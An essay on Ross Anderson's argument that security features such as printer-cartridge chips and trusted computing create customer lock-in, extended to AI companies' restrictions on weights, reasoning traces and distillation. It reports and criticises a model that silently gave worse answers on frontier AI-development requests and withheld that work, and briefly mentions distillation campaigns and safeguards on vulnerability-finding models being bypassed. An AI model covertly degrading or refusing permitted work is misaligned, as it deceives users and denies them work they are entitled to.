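# Ross Anderson's argument that security can serve lock-in, and its use against AI companies

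## How a security feature can tie customers to a seller

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than staying. Among other methods, companies can create lock-in with a security feature that looks like protection while making a product work only with the same seller's other products. Critics of the leading AI companies now make a related charge, that safety measures and safety laws shut out rivals. The reasoning behind this charge developed around 2000, in arguments about printers and personal computers.

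Much of this argument comes from Ross Anderson (died 2024), a security engineer at the University of Cambridge and the author of the textbook *Security Engineering*. He helped start the field of security economics, which traces many security failures to bad incentives rather than technical mistakes.

In his 2003 paper *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, Anderson wrote that security mechanisms often "favour the interests of those who pay for them" over those of the customers they supposedly protect. His example was the GSM mobile phone. Phone companies advertised its authentication and encryption as a benefit to subscribers, because criminals could easily clone the older analogue phones and eavesdrop on them. But cloning had mostly cost the phone companies money. Once GSM made it hard, criminals bought phones with stolen credit cards, which cost the banks, or robbed people of their phones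 in the street, which cost the customers. Anderson also argued that GSM hardly improved privacy, since police and intelligence agencies do almost all the eavesdropping and can intercept unencrypted calls on the backbone network.

### The printer and its cartridge

A printer maker sells the printer cheaply and earns the money back on ink. Economists call this two-part pricing, or "razors and blades", after King Camp Gillette's disposable razor blades. It lets one model suit both a household that prints little and an office that prints a lot, because the office pays far more through its cartridges. Anyone who refills cartridges or makes compatible ones undermines this pricing, because customers can buy the cheap printer and get ink elsewhere.

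Printer makers responded by putting a chip in the cartridge, a practice Anderson traced back to the Xerox N24 of 1996. He used the term accessory control for the general technique of using cryptography to make a device reject parts or supplies that its maker has not approved. Certicom, a cryptography company owned by BlackBerry, explains the process in a sales document for printer makers. In the factory, the maker signs the cartridge's data with a secret key and stores the digital signature in the chip. When someone inserts the cartridge, the printer uses the maker's certificate, stored in its software, to check that the signature matches the data. A copyist could duplicate a fixed signature, so in a stronger design the printer sends the chip a challenge, which the chip must sign with a key kept in tamper-resistant hardware.

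Certicom also suggests bits that the printer can set only once, as the cartridge goes from new to in use to empty, so that only a licensed firm can put a refurbished cartridge back into service. The chip in a competing product, Rambus' *CryptoFirewall Consumable Protection System*, contains a counter that runs down during printing. When the counter reaches zero, the chip can no longer authenticate, even if the cartridge is refilled.

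The printer maker decides what happens when a cartridge fails the check. Some printers won't print at all; others, as Anderson described, silently drop from 1,200 dots per inch to 300. Even HP's own cartridges for one model expired after 30 months in the printer, or four and a half years after manufacture. Without competition from rival cartridges, the maker can charge more for ink. The law firm Bradley's *HP Facing Antitrust Class Action Alleging Unlawful Self-Preferencing* (2024) summarises a proposed class action in which American customers alleged that HP's firmware updates (changes to the printer's built-in software) disabled printers with other brands' cartridges while HP raised its own cartridge prices.

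The companies that sell these chips are fairly open about their purpose. Certicom describes its product as a way of "preserving after market printer cartridge revenue", names competition from other suppliers as the obstacle, and offers to "shut out aftermarket companies or legitimately license them". Rambus puts more emphasis on counterfeits, which it says can print badly and damage printers. Using figures from around 2010, it values them at $2.4 billion a year, or 4% of the ink and toner market. It also counts off-brand supplies, a separate 16% of the market, because it says they too can disappoint customers. Both firms list benefits to the user, and Certicom mentions recycling. Sales pitches to printer makers naturally focus on printer makers' revenue, so these documents can't show why any particular company bought the chips, but they are decent evidence of what the sellers thought printer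 makers wanted.

Printer makers give the public other reasons. HP says that its version, "dynamic security", protects the quality of the customer's experience, the integrity of the printing system and HP's intellectual property. Refilled cartridges still work if they keep an original HP chip. This concession helps refillers, but it also weakens HP's argument about quality, because the printer is checking the chip and not the ink. Phone makers justified battery authentication in a similar way. In 1998, Motorola presented its system as a safety measure for customers.

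### What a captive customer is worth

Cartridge chips are an example of tying, which means making one product work only with another from the same seller. To estimate what locked-in customers are worth, Anderson used a result by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian that a software company's value equals its customers' total switching costs. Switching costs are everything a customer must spend to move to a competitor, including retraining, converting files and lost time.

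Two moves in the market enforce the equality. If customers were worth more to the company than it would cost them to leave, a competitor could pay their moving costs, win them over and still make a profit. If they were worth less, the company could raise its prices and nobody would go. Put as a formula, with every amount taken over the life of the product, a customer who could have an equally good rival product for *c*, and who would spend *s* on moving to it, stays as long as the present supplier's price *p* satisfies

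*p* ≤ *c* + *s*.

If the rival product is free, the supplier can charge at most *s*. If supplying one more copy also costs almost nothing, that charge is nearly all profit, and the business is worth roughly the sum of *s* over all customers. Real customers don't always make this calculation, and rival products are seldom equally good. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) conceded that the theory has "ifs and buts", but added that software executives know the basic idea well.

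Anderson gives an example in *Economics*, a chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook. A firm with 100 staff has paid $150 a copy for Microsoft Office, $15,000 in all, and could move to LibreOffice, which is free. If installing the new program, retraining the staff and converting the files would cost $10,000, the firm gains $5,000 by switching, so it switches. If the move would cost $20,000, the firm stays, and Microsoft could charge up to $50 more a copy before switching became worthwhile. Prices should therefore drift towards the point where the licence bill is about equal to the cost of switching.

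Anderson thought the important consequence was the effect on a company's incentives. He reasoned that if Microsoft could make it twice as hard for customers to leave, the value of its software business ought to double. A security feature that makes files harder to move can therefore be profitable even if it makes no customer safer.

There is some evidence from prices. The 2008 edition of the textbook used the same example with Office at $500 a copy. By 2019 Anderson saw standalone copies on sale for between $59.99 and £164, and he credited online services such as Google Docs, which worked much like Office and so made it cheaper to switch. Free competitors to Office already existed in 2003, so a lack of free alternatives can't have kept the price up, which supports his explanation. But Google Docs was also a new kind of product with its own attractions, and a single price history isn't enough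 to separate their effect from that of lower switching costs. Microsoft then pushed customers towards subscriptions, which also fits the theory. An online service at $30 a year earns more than a $60 program that someone keeps for five or even seven years, and the provider now also looks after the customer's data, which gives the customer a new reason to stay.

### Varian's objection

Varian (2002), in *New Chips Can Keep a Tight Rein on Consumers*, a column for the *New York Times*, doubted that printer makers were doing much harm by tying ink to their printers. He argued that the harm from tying depends on how competitive the markets are. If several companies compete to sell printers, a maker that expects, say, $60 of ink profit from each customer can take up to $60 off the printer to win the sale, and so can its rivals. Buyers then pay more for ink and less for printers. Tying becomes worrying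 when the main product faces little competition, because the seller can use tying to extend a monopoly into a second market. Varian's examples were operating systems and entertainment content.

Anderson had a reservation even about printers. Users often find uses for a product that its maker never imagined. At the time, researchers were filling inkjet cartridges with magnetic ink to print electronic circuits. A printer that accepts only approved cartridges blocks such experiments, and a discount on the printer does not make up for that loss.

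Anderson at first accepted Varian's view and repeated it in the 2008 edition. In *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of the 2020 edition, he wrote: "I have since changed my mind." He thought that competition was shrinking as one industry after another put software in its products. John Deere, for instance, had fitted tractors with locks that left farmers paying a $230 call-out fee and $135 an hour for a technician to authorise a spare part. He also objected to the waste caused by a General Electric refrigerator that turned off its filtered water unless the owner bought a $54.99 filter every six months. Anderson's household used a filter for about five years. He also saw a danger to safety. Early in the covid pandemic, some hospitals ran short of batteries for their 3M respirators. Authentication chips had let 3M charge over $200 for batteries that cost $5 to make, and the company would not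 give other suppliers the keys.

Shrinking competition doesn't refute Varian's logic, but it may mean that his condition holds less often. Waste and danger are harder for him to answer, because they can arise even in competitive markets, and a cheap printer doesn't help the people who bear them. Varian's bargain is also less fair to buyers who can't foresee the price of ink. Anderson noted that consumers look more at the sticker price than at the total cost of ownership, and someone who chose a printer because it accepted cheap cartridges gets no refund when an update later blocks them.

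### The printer cases in court

Printer makers also tried to use the law to protect their cartridge chips. Lexmark sued Static Control, which had reverse-engineered its chips, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against circumventing copyright protection. In February 2003 a judge ordered Static Control to stop selling compatible chips, but Lexmark lost on appeal in 2004. Anderson took the outcome to mean that printer makers were free to hire the best cryptographers they could find to lock out competitors, who were free to hire the best codebreakers to get around the lock.

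Lexmark then turned to patents, suing Impression Products, a small West Virginia company that modified used Lexmark cartridges to sell them refilled. As Fortune (2017) reported, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that Lexmark could not use its patents to stop such sales. Both defeats took away legal ways to stop competitors, but Lexmark could still use technical ones. Competitors have a right to try to break the lock, but a well-designed chip may still stop them.

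In September 2016 many HP printers stopped accepting other companies' cartridges. HP's chief operating officer, Jon Flaxman, admitted that HP had not been transparent enough, but defended the restriction as protection for customers against "counterfeit and third-party ink cartridges" (Fortune, 2016). HP had sold about 220,000 of the printers in Australia. After the country's competition regulator took up the lack of disclosure, HP gave a binding promise to compensate customers it had not told about the restriction (ACCC, *HP to compensate printer customers*).

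HP has prevailed so far in the American class action. Judge Martha Pacold dismissed the claims in September 2025. She wrote that HP did have leverage to make the plaintiffs buy its ink, but that it came from their "earlier decisions to make HP their printer brand of choice" and not from HP's position in the printer market (quoted in MLex, *HP beats US tying case over cartridges*, 2025). She was very nearly describing lock-in, and on her reading lock-in alone does not make an unlawful tie. The customers amended their complaint and lost again, Vasant reported in September (*HP wins dismissal of amended US antitrust claims over printer ink cartridges*, 2026). The rulings concern whether the plaintiffs alleged enough to proceed, and do not establish that the lockout does customers no harm.

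The US Federal Trade Commission gives weight to much the same condition as Varian. In an appeals court brief in another aftermarket case, it argued that plaintiffs should face a lighter burden in defining the aftermarket when the seller already has market power in the main product (FTC 2025).

Printer firmware updates repair security flaws, but some have left people unable to print with the ink they already had, as Ortiz (2026) warned in November in *Should You Update Your Printer's Firmware?*. Owners who skip an update to avoid being locked out may therefore miss the repairs too. One customer with a newly blocked cartridge was told in a reply on the HP Support Community that this was "not a malfunction" but a security feature.

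### Two tests for a security feature

A printer cartridge chip creates lock-in for the printer's owner, who can escape the expensive ink only by buying another printer. The chip is also a barrier to entry, which is a cost or rule that a new firm must overcome before it can compete. A new ink company must break the chip, buy a licence or salvage old chips. Lock-in and barriers to entry can each occur alone. A company may lock in its existing customers while newcomers compete freely for everyone else, and an expensive licensing rule can keep newcomers out of a market whose customers could easily change supplier. "Moat" covers both, since it means any lasting barrier that protects a company's profits from competitors.

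Anderson offered two ways to judge such a feature. He developed them for "trusted computing", a plan to put a verification chip in every PC, but they apply equally to ink cartridges. In his FAQ, he answered the remark that PC security is surely a good thing by asking "security for whom?", meaning whose interests the control protects and against whom. A cartridge chip protects the printer maker, including against the printer's owner.

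His other test, which he proposed to legislators, is whether the control raises or lowers consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a product and what they do pay. A student who would pay $4,000 a month for a flat and gets it for $1,000 has a monthly surplus of $3,000. For printers, the calculation has to include the discount on the machine as well as the extra cost of the ink, so answering Varian's objection requires evidence about prices.

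The two tests can give different answers. Anderson's FAQ mentions an example from Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe. A car's odometer should resist tampering by the car's owner, who might otherwise wind it back before a sale. This security works against the owner but benefits car buyers as a group. Neither test requires proof of a dishonest motive. HP's engineers may sincerely believe that they are sparing customers bad ink, but the chip will still protect HP's cartridge sales. A company that wants only higher profits may, in a competitive market, sell printers so cheaply that people who print little save money overall.

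## Trusted computing: the prediction, the reply and the outcome

A company that wanted to lock customers in with a chip, as the printer makers did, first had to design or buy one. Hardware makers could afford this, but most software companies could not. Anderson expected trusted computing to remove this obstacle by putting a security chip in every PC and letting any software seller use it to lock customers in.

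Trusted computing means hardware and software that let outside parties verify what a computer is running and withhold data or keys if they do not approve. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999 to write a standard for a security chip, now known as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). John Markoff reported in *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* (2002) that their stated aims were to ensure privacy and protect intellectual property, and that they expected the system to help detect viruses and secure online shopping and banking. In June 2002, Microsoft announced Palladium, a version of Windows planned for 2004 that would combine a security chip with new processor features to run protected programs. By mid-2003, the alliance had become the Trusted Computing Group and Palladium had become the Next-Generation Secure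 Computing Base.

Anderson argued in a paper just before the Palladium announcement that the TCPA standard would "favor incumbents, penalize challengers and slow down the pace of innovation". He published the first version of his FAQ that summer and a heavily revised version in August 2003.

### How the chip would lock a document

When the PC starts, the chip stores a hash of the machine's state, which is a short number calculated from its software and hardware details. The hash changes if any of those details change, but it doesn't show whether the software is good or bad.

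A program can then "seal" data by encrypting it so that the chip releases the key only if the hash matches an approved value. If a virus has altered the operating system, the hash doesn't match and the data stays locked. The same happens if the owner has deliberately installed a different operating system. The PC can still run ordinary programs, but it cannot open the sealed data.

Next, the chip can prove the machine's state to another computer, a step called remote attestation. In Anderson's example, a Disney server checks that a PC is running an authorised media player, shielded from copying tools. If the check succeeds, the server sends an encrypted copy of *Snow White*, and the chip gives the key only to that player.

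The application's owner decides what counts as satisfactory. The player downloads its rules from a server the owner controls, and the rules can cover much more than security. Disney could require particular hardware, limit viewing to certain countries, or have the player charge a dollar per viewing.

Attestation is the step that matters most for competition. Seth Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, explained why for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Some online banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned other browsers away. Users got around both by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would stop that trick from working, and any website with enough market power could then dictate its visitors' software.

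When Word and WordPerfect were competing for the market, the developers of each worked out how to read the other's files while making their own harder to read. The law often allows this kind of reverse engineering, as it does with cartridge chips, but Anderson thought that competitors would almost never manage to read files sealed with strong cryptography.

### The law firm and its thousand clients

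Anderson's main example was a law firm that wants to move from Microsoft Office to the free OpenOffice. In 2003 it had to install the new program, train its staff and convert its files. Suppose that five years later it holds protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients. The clients may have set rules for these documents, such as allowing only three named partners to read them. To move the files, the firm needs a signed digital certificate from every client giving permission.

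If each permission took an hour of work at $50, a thousand would cost $50,000, over three times the $15,000 that the 100-person firm in Anderson's textbook example paid for Office. Refusals would be worse. Some business relationships do break down, and even if 99% of clients agreed, ten of the thousand would refuse. Anderson noted that the firm might have to keep those clients' documents for six years in case one of them sued for malpractice. It would then have to run a Microsoft system alongside the new one, which would remove much of the reason for leaving Microsoft.

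Anderson was thinking of this kind of trap when he reasoned that doubling switching costs should double the value of Microsoft's software business. He thought this prospect helped explain why Microsoft was suddenly spending hundreds of millions of dollars on security after neglecting it for decades. Bill Gates had said that the company started with music but came to see email and documents as "far more interesting domains".

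The doubling depends on customers accepting the technology before they notice what it will cost them. A law firm that notices in time might refuse protected documents from the start. Anderson reasoned that partners, who are jointly liable for one another's work, may object to files they cannot read, and that the partners who can read them could leave or die. But he expected pressure from others who had adopted the technology to overcome such resistance. An owner could always turn the chip off, but would then lose the keys to protected files, and Anderson warned that by 2008 this might be "simply intolerable".

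Anderson also mentioned a legal incentive, which he attributed to "a cynic". Microsoft had recently settled an antitrust case with the US Department of Justice. The settlement obliged it to share information about its interfaces and protocols with competitors, except where security was involved. Microsoft therefore had a reason to call everything it made security-sensitive. Anderson didn't fully endorse this explanation. He noted that Intel, AMD, IBM and HP were also investing heavily in trusted computing without facing any immediate antitrust threat, so the settlement can't explain their investment, though it could have added to Microsoft's motives.

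Microsoft replied to its critics that its system would not censor anyone's data or take control of their computers. It said the system would only let an application enforce a policy that the user and the provider had agreed on. Anderson answered that this moved control up to the applications, where Microsoft already had the dominant products in Office and Media Player. He added that a competing Linux system might need approval from dozens of content companies, and that there would be no central authority to sue if they refused.

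### Safford's reply

The most detailed rebuttal came from David Safford, a researcher at IBM, which was already selling PCs with such chips. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) answered the first version of Anderson's FAQ and two other critics. Safford was giving his own views, and he had checked his claims on a machine that ran both Windows and Linux.

Safford's first complaint was that Anderson had lumped together the TCPA chip, Palladium, and digital rights management (DRM), software that controls the copying of music and films. Safford defended only the chip. He called DRM "stupid" and warned that Microsoft could use its patents to keep Linux from using Palladium's hardware. But he thought condemning the chip because a bad application might use it was like banning encryption because terrorists might use it. The distinction was fair in 2002, when it was unclear whether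 Palladium would use the TCPA chip at all. It was a weaker objection to the revised FAQ. By October 2003, Schoen found that the TCPA and Palladium designs were converging and thought it reasonable to discuss them as one architecture.

Safford's account of what the chip did was well supported. In the first version, Anderson had written that the chip "takes charge" when the PC boots, checks the hardware against an approved list and looks for revoked serial numbers. He also claimed that it would keep checking for pirated software even after the owner had turned it off. Safford replied that the chip does not execute anything. It receives requests and returns answers, and the TCPA specification contained no approved list or revocation list. Mark Ryan's University of Birmingham lecture slides, *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) introduction* (2009), likewise describe the chip as a passive device that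 does not monitor or prohibit anything.

In the revised FAQ, Anderson called the chip "a passive monitoring component" and dropped the claim about pirated software. He presented the passive chip as a change from the initial design, but Safford had tested a passive chip in 2002, so Anderson's first description of the hardware was probably wrong from the start. Anderson kept the approved list and the revoked serial numbers, but now said that Microsoft's operating system would handle them. Safford had not defended Palladium, and his evidence about the chip doesn't settle whether Microsoft planned such checks. Microsoft publicly denied that there would be any central certification. Anderson also still wrote that software would need a certificate acceptable to the consortium, a claim Safford had called "pure invention".

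Safford next argued that the designers had not built the chip to resist its owner. They wanted to stop attacks by outside software, and they had left resistance to physical tampering out of the goals for the chip's security evaluation. DRM needs much stronger protection, because it guards against the owner. As a description of the chips then on sale, this holds against both versions, but it answers the fear about films better than the fear about lock-in. One skilled hobbyist who breaks a film's protection can put a copy online for everyone. A law firm is very unlikely to attack the hardware that guards its clients' confidential files, so even weak protection could keep it locked in. Tamper resistance has also grown. Microsoft's *Trusted Platform Module Technology Overview* lists "multiple physical security mechanisms" in the chip.

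Finally, Safford said that the chip protected its owner's secrets. It creates private keys internally and never releases them unencrypted, so a virus can't steal them. If malicious software tampers with the operating system, the chip won't unseal the owner's data. Anderson had claimed in both versions that trusted computing destroyed value for users, and dismissed its use against viruses because viruses exploit features of programs such as Outlook. Safford conceded that the chip could not repair badly designed programs, but said it could limit the damage. His answer counts against both versions, and Schoen agreed that sealed storage was a clever solution to a real problem.

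Safford did not discuss switching costs. Anderson's first FAQ had only a few sentences on them, and he added the law firm example the following year. The comparison with encryption would still apply, since a tool that can lock in a law firm can also protect its files. Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, suggested a way to separate the two uses. Only a PC's owner would be able to make its chip attest to software that the PC wasn't running. Owners could still find out whether someone had altered their computers, but websites and software companies could no longer rely on the chip's attestation to exclude competing programs.

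The companies in the consortium resisted the idea of an override. That suggests that they valued attestation for what it offered third parties as well as owners, but it doesn't prove that they wanted lock-in, because an override would also have made attestation useless for other purposes, such as stopping people from cheating in online games. The consortium was aware of the danger to competition. EFF (2004) noted that the consortium's own design principles mentioned risks to competition and interoperability.

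### What became of the prediction

In 2003 Microsoft released part of the system as Information Rights Management, a feature of Windows Server 2003. The feature was meant to let senders stop recipients from copying an email, or make the email vanish after a month. Microsoft planned for trusted computing hardware to enforce such rules later across all of Windows. In *Copyright and DRM* (2020), Anderson wrote that "Corporate America didn't like the lock-in" and that Microsoft could not get the operating-system mechanisms to work.

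Anderson's forecast failed partly because customers shared his worry. He had assumed that they would find the system too useful, or too widespread, to refuse. But he thought cloud services had still brought the industry "not too far from" where trusted computing would have taken it. Office 365 and Gmail can easily restrict what people do with a document, because the provider runs the software on its own computers and needs no special chip in the customer's PC. These restrictions don't work well across providers, which gives a firm a reason to stay with the service its clients use. Anderson had already written in 2008 that selling software as an online service might give the seller control of customers' data and "impressive lockin".

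The comparison with the cloud is only partly convincing. Anderson did not claim that a law firm now needs a thousand signed permissions to change its software. The move online also produced Google Docs, which he credited with lowering the price of Office, whereas a doubling of switching costs should have raised it. He was better at predicting that software companies would look for ways to hold customers' data than how they would do it.

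Most modern PCs have a Trusted Platform Module, and Windows 11 requires one, according to Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* Windows uses the chip to protect sign-in PINs and biometric data, and to store the keys for BitLocker, which encrypts the hard drive in case the computer is lost or stolen. These uses are very close to the ones Safford described. Anderson was right about one technical detail, that the chip would move inside the main processor. Microsoft's Pluton design puts it there, which removes a connection that attackers could otherwise target.

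Remote attestation exists on PCs too, mainly for employers. Practical 365's *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context* describes how a company laptop can send a record of its state to a server when it starts, and the server compares that record with those from healthy machines. The company usually owns both the laptop and the data, so attestation protects the owner, though not always the employee using the laptop.

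Attesting to the state of a stranger's PC is harder. Cyberax (2025), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, explained in *Yes for DRM* that nobody can calculate in advance what hash an arbitrary PC should produce. An employer can install the software itself and record the result, but a games company or a film studio can't. Cyberax was answering another reader, excors (2025), who had pointed out in *Yes for DRM* that the game Valorant does use attestation to some extent, probably to recognise the machines of banned players.

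Film protection, the use that started the argument, seems to rely on hardware other than the TPM. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns against DRM, claimed that most big streaming services use the TPM to decrypt video. Security developer Matthew Garrett replied in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* (2025) that the graphics processor does this. The foundation's own founder, Richard Stallman, had concluded by 2015 in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that the TPM was "a total failure" as a basis for DRM, but in 2022 he added that the newer version, TPM 2.0, could support it.

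Schoen's warning about banks has come closest to being fulfilled, on phones. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether a phone is running an official version of Android. As a result, Stallman reported, some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified Android without some of the usual proprietary software. A bank has good reason to avoid phones that criminals have tampered with, but if it accepts only Google's official versions, it also turns away customers who deliberately chose a different system. Unlike the browser users of 2003, these customers can't easily disguise what they are running.

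## Restrictions that AI companies place on their own models

Anderson lived to see ChatGPT, but he does not seem to have applied his lock-in argument to AI companies. The broadcaster NTD featured him in a report on the risks of AI before the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. His closest remark on competition seems to be in a 2023 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, his research group's blog. He and his colleagues had shown that models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation, until their text becomes garbage. As AI-written text filled the web, he expected newcomers to struggle to collect good training data, "giving an advantage to firms which already did that". This is a barrier to entry, but companies don't create it deliberately or present it as security. Other people have accused AI companies of using safety to shut out rivals.

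Anderson's general account fits what these critics have in mind. In *Economics*, he wrote that when a security mechanism controls compatibility, the likely "attackers" are the equipment's owners or new firms with compatible products, rather than malicious outsiders. An AI company's restriction may stop criminals, customers or competitors, and often stops some of each.

### Closed weights and hidden reasoning

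A model's weights are the numbers set in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Customers of a closed model have to send their requests to the company or its cloud partners, so they can't move the model to a cheaper host or keep using it after the company withdraws it.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size and training methods. By July 2026, when an argument broke out over open weights, Anthropic was giving only safety reasons. The argument began with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). When the US government considered restrictions, dozens of companies responded by signing Nvidia's *Open Weights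 and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that compared open weights to the open-source software behind most of the internet. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model, and accused it of wanting to ban whatever makes such models good.

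Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic statement that he had never wanted a ban. He said that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He worried that once a model's weights are released, its developer can't easily monitor it or apply safeguards, and can never take the weights back. The letter held that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubted this for biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

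It is hard to dispute that released weights can't be taken back, but this only justifies keeping dangerous models closed. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so his argument doesn't explain why Anthropic also keeps its older and weaker models closed, and the obvious explanation is commercial. Still, a company that keeps its weights private is only declining to help its competitors, as most companies do, whereas a cartridge chip makes the customer's own printer reject a competitor's product.

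Companies also withhold some of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Competitors can use this text to train their own models to imitate the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic built detectors for such requests. Hiding the reasoning mainly hinders competitors, but customers also lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

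### Bans on distillation and on building competitors

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Anthropic accepts that it is a legitimate method, which companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but objects when competitors do it to Claude. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

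Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking distillation. A distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Distillation also takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it helps Chinese companies get around US controls on the export of advanced chips.

Many people found the complaint hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. That bears on whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but has little to do with whether distilled models are dangerous. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also raised the hypocrisy, but made a better objection: Anthropic sells models to the US government and for defence, so its argument about China concerns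 which state should have powerful AI. The firm said this was "not a safety argument", though it might be correct as US policy.

Anthropic's terms of service are also broader than either of its reasons requires. They forbid anyone, including an American startup with excellent safeguards, to use Claude to develop competing models. A rule against removing safeguards or evading export controls would not need to cover that startup.

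Limited evidence suggests that an effective ban on distillation would probably delay competitors rather than exclude them. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founder of ByteDance, TikTok's original owner, forbade its researchers to distil other companies' models and accepted that progress would be slower. The size of the delay is hard to judge, partly because people disagree about who has distilled what. US officials suggested that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but people who spoke to Techdirt couldn't see how, since Fable 5 had been released so recently.

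Anthropic placed a more direct restriction on Fable 5 itself. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, the company announced limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quoted the passage at length. When someone asked a risky question about cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 openly passed it to a weaker model. When someone asked for help with training systems for a large model, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. Some printers similarly printed at a lower quality, without telling the user, when fitted with a rival's cartridge.

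Anthropic said it set the limits because recent models can speed up AI development and it did not want to help "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also feared that academics would be unable to test the model properly. Anthropic soon apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether (Willison, 2026).

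A restriction could affect almost no traffic, as the 0.03% figure suggests, and still matter a great deal for competition, because the very few customers who build frontier models are Anthropic's competitors. Making the limits visible dealt with the deception, and customers can now take the work elsewhere, but the safety reason is as weak as before. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic adds to the danger whenever it uses its own models to build the next ones. Anthropic could answer that it trusts its own precautions more than those of companies that break its terms. It may be right, but that answer relies on Anthropic's judgment of its own competitors.

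### Models for chosen users

The third kind of restriction is the easiest to justify on security grounds. In spring 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and at first offered it only to selected organisations that could use it to fix them. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted companies and Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, to everyone else.

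This restriction blocks attackers, but also ordinary customers and independent researchers. It doesn't look much like lock-in, because Anthropic was turning away people who wanted to pay. Critics suspected it was advertising, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. Masnick (2026), who edits Techdirt, thought the announcement was probably somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him Mythos was good and useful but not magical. Soon after the June release, someone found a way around the safeguards, the US government put export controls on both models, and Anthropic then shut off access to them. The government evidently took the danger seriously, although it may have relied partly on the company's own description of what the models could do. Outsiders can rarely check such descriptions, because the restriction keeps them from seeing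 the evidence.

### Harm to people outside the sale

Anderson's question, "security for whom?", has a different answer for each restriction. Limiting Mythos protects everyone who depends on vulnerable software, including people who will never buy anything from Anthropic. The ban on distillation protects Anthropic's investment, and may also protect the public if the copies would lack safeguards. The hidden limits in Fable 5 protected Anthropic against some of its paying customers, much as chips in printer cartridges protect printer makers against theirs.

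Anderson's other test, consumer surplus, counts against the ban on distillation, at least at first, because buyers gain from the cheaper models that distillation produces. Over a longer period, the ban could benefit buyers. Anderson explained in *Economics* that researchers do not capture the full benefit of what they publish, so society gets less research than it should, perhaps a quarter of the ideal amount. Patents and copyrights address this by granting a temporary monopoly. If competitors could copy every new model cheaply, companies might invest less in making them. This is a reasonable argument for some protection, but a company that relies on it should present it as an argument about investment rather than safety.

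Consumer surplus also leaves out harm to third parties. A bad ink cartridge can spoil the buyer's documents or, at worst, the buyer's printer, but a misused AI model can harm people who neither bought nor sold it. Economists call such side effects externalities, and Anderson gave the example of a coal fire that heats one house while the neighbours get the smell and ash. Insecure computers were another of his examples, because criminals can use them to attack other people. He also thought that many aspects of security are public goods, like air defence, which markets undersupply.

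A fuller test would therefore count both sides. Suppose a restriction costs buyers *L* a year in higher prices and lost uses, and reduces the expected harm to everyone else by *H*. It is worth having if

*H* > *L*,

provided that no milder measure would work as well. Take a restriction that costs buyers $50 million a year and is meant to prevent a misuse that would do $10 billion of damage. It would have to lower the yearly chance of that misuse by at least half a percentage point. For a model that could help start a pandemic, that might be easy. For one that helps a startup build a slightly better coding assistant, it is very unlikely.

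Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the companies that know the most about their models also profit from high estimates. Anderson noted that security vendors tend to "talk up the threats". He thought government action was usually the best way to deal with threats that come from a few actors, as in air defence. Harm to third parties is therefore a good reason to restrict dangerous models, but not necessarily a good reason to let the seller decide what to restrict.

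### Safety-washing

Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain why bad security products can dominate a market. If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they may as well buy the cheapest, so sellers have much more reason to make their products look better than to improve them. Buyers have a similar problem when a company advertises its AI model as safe.

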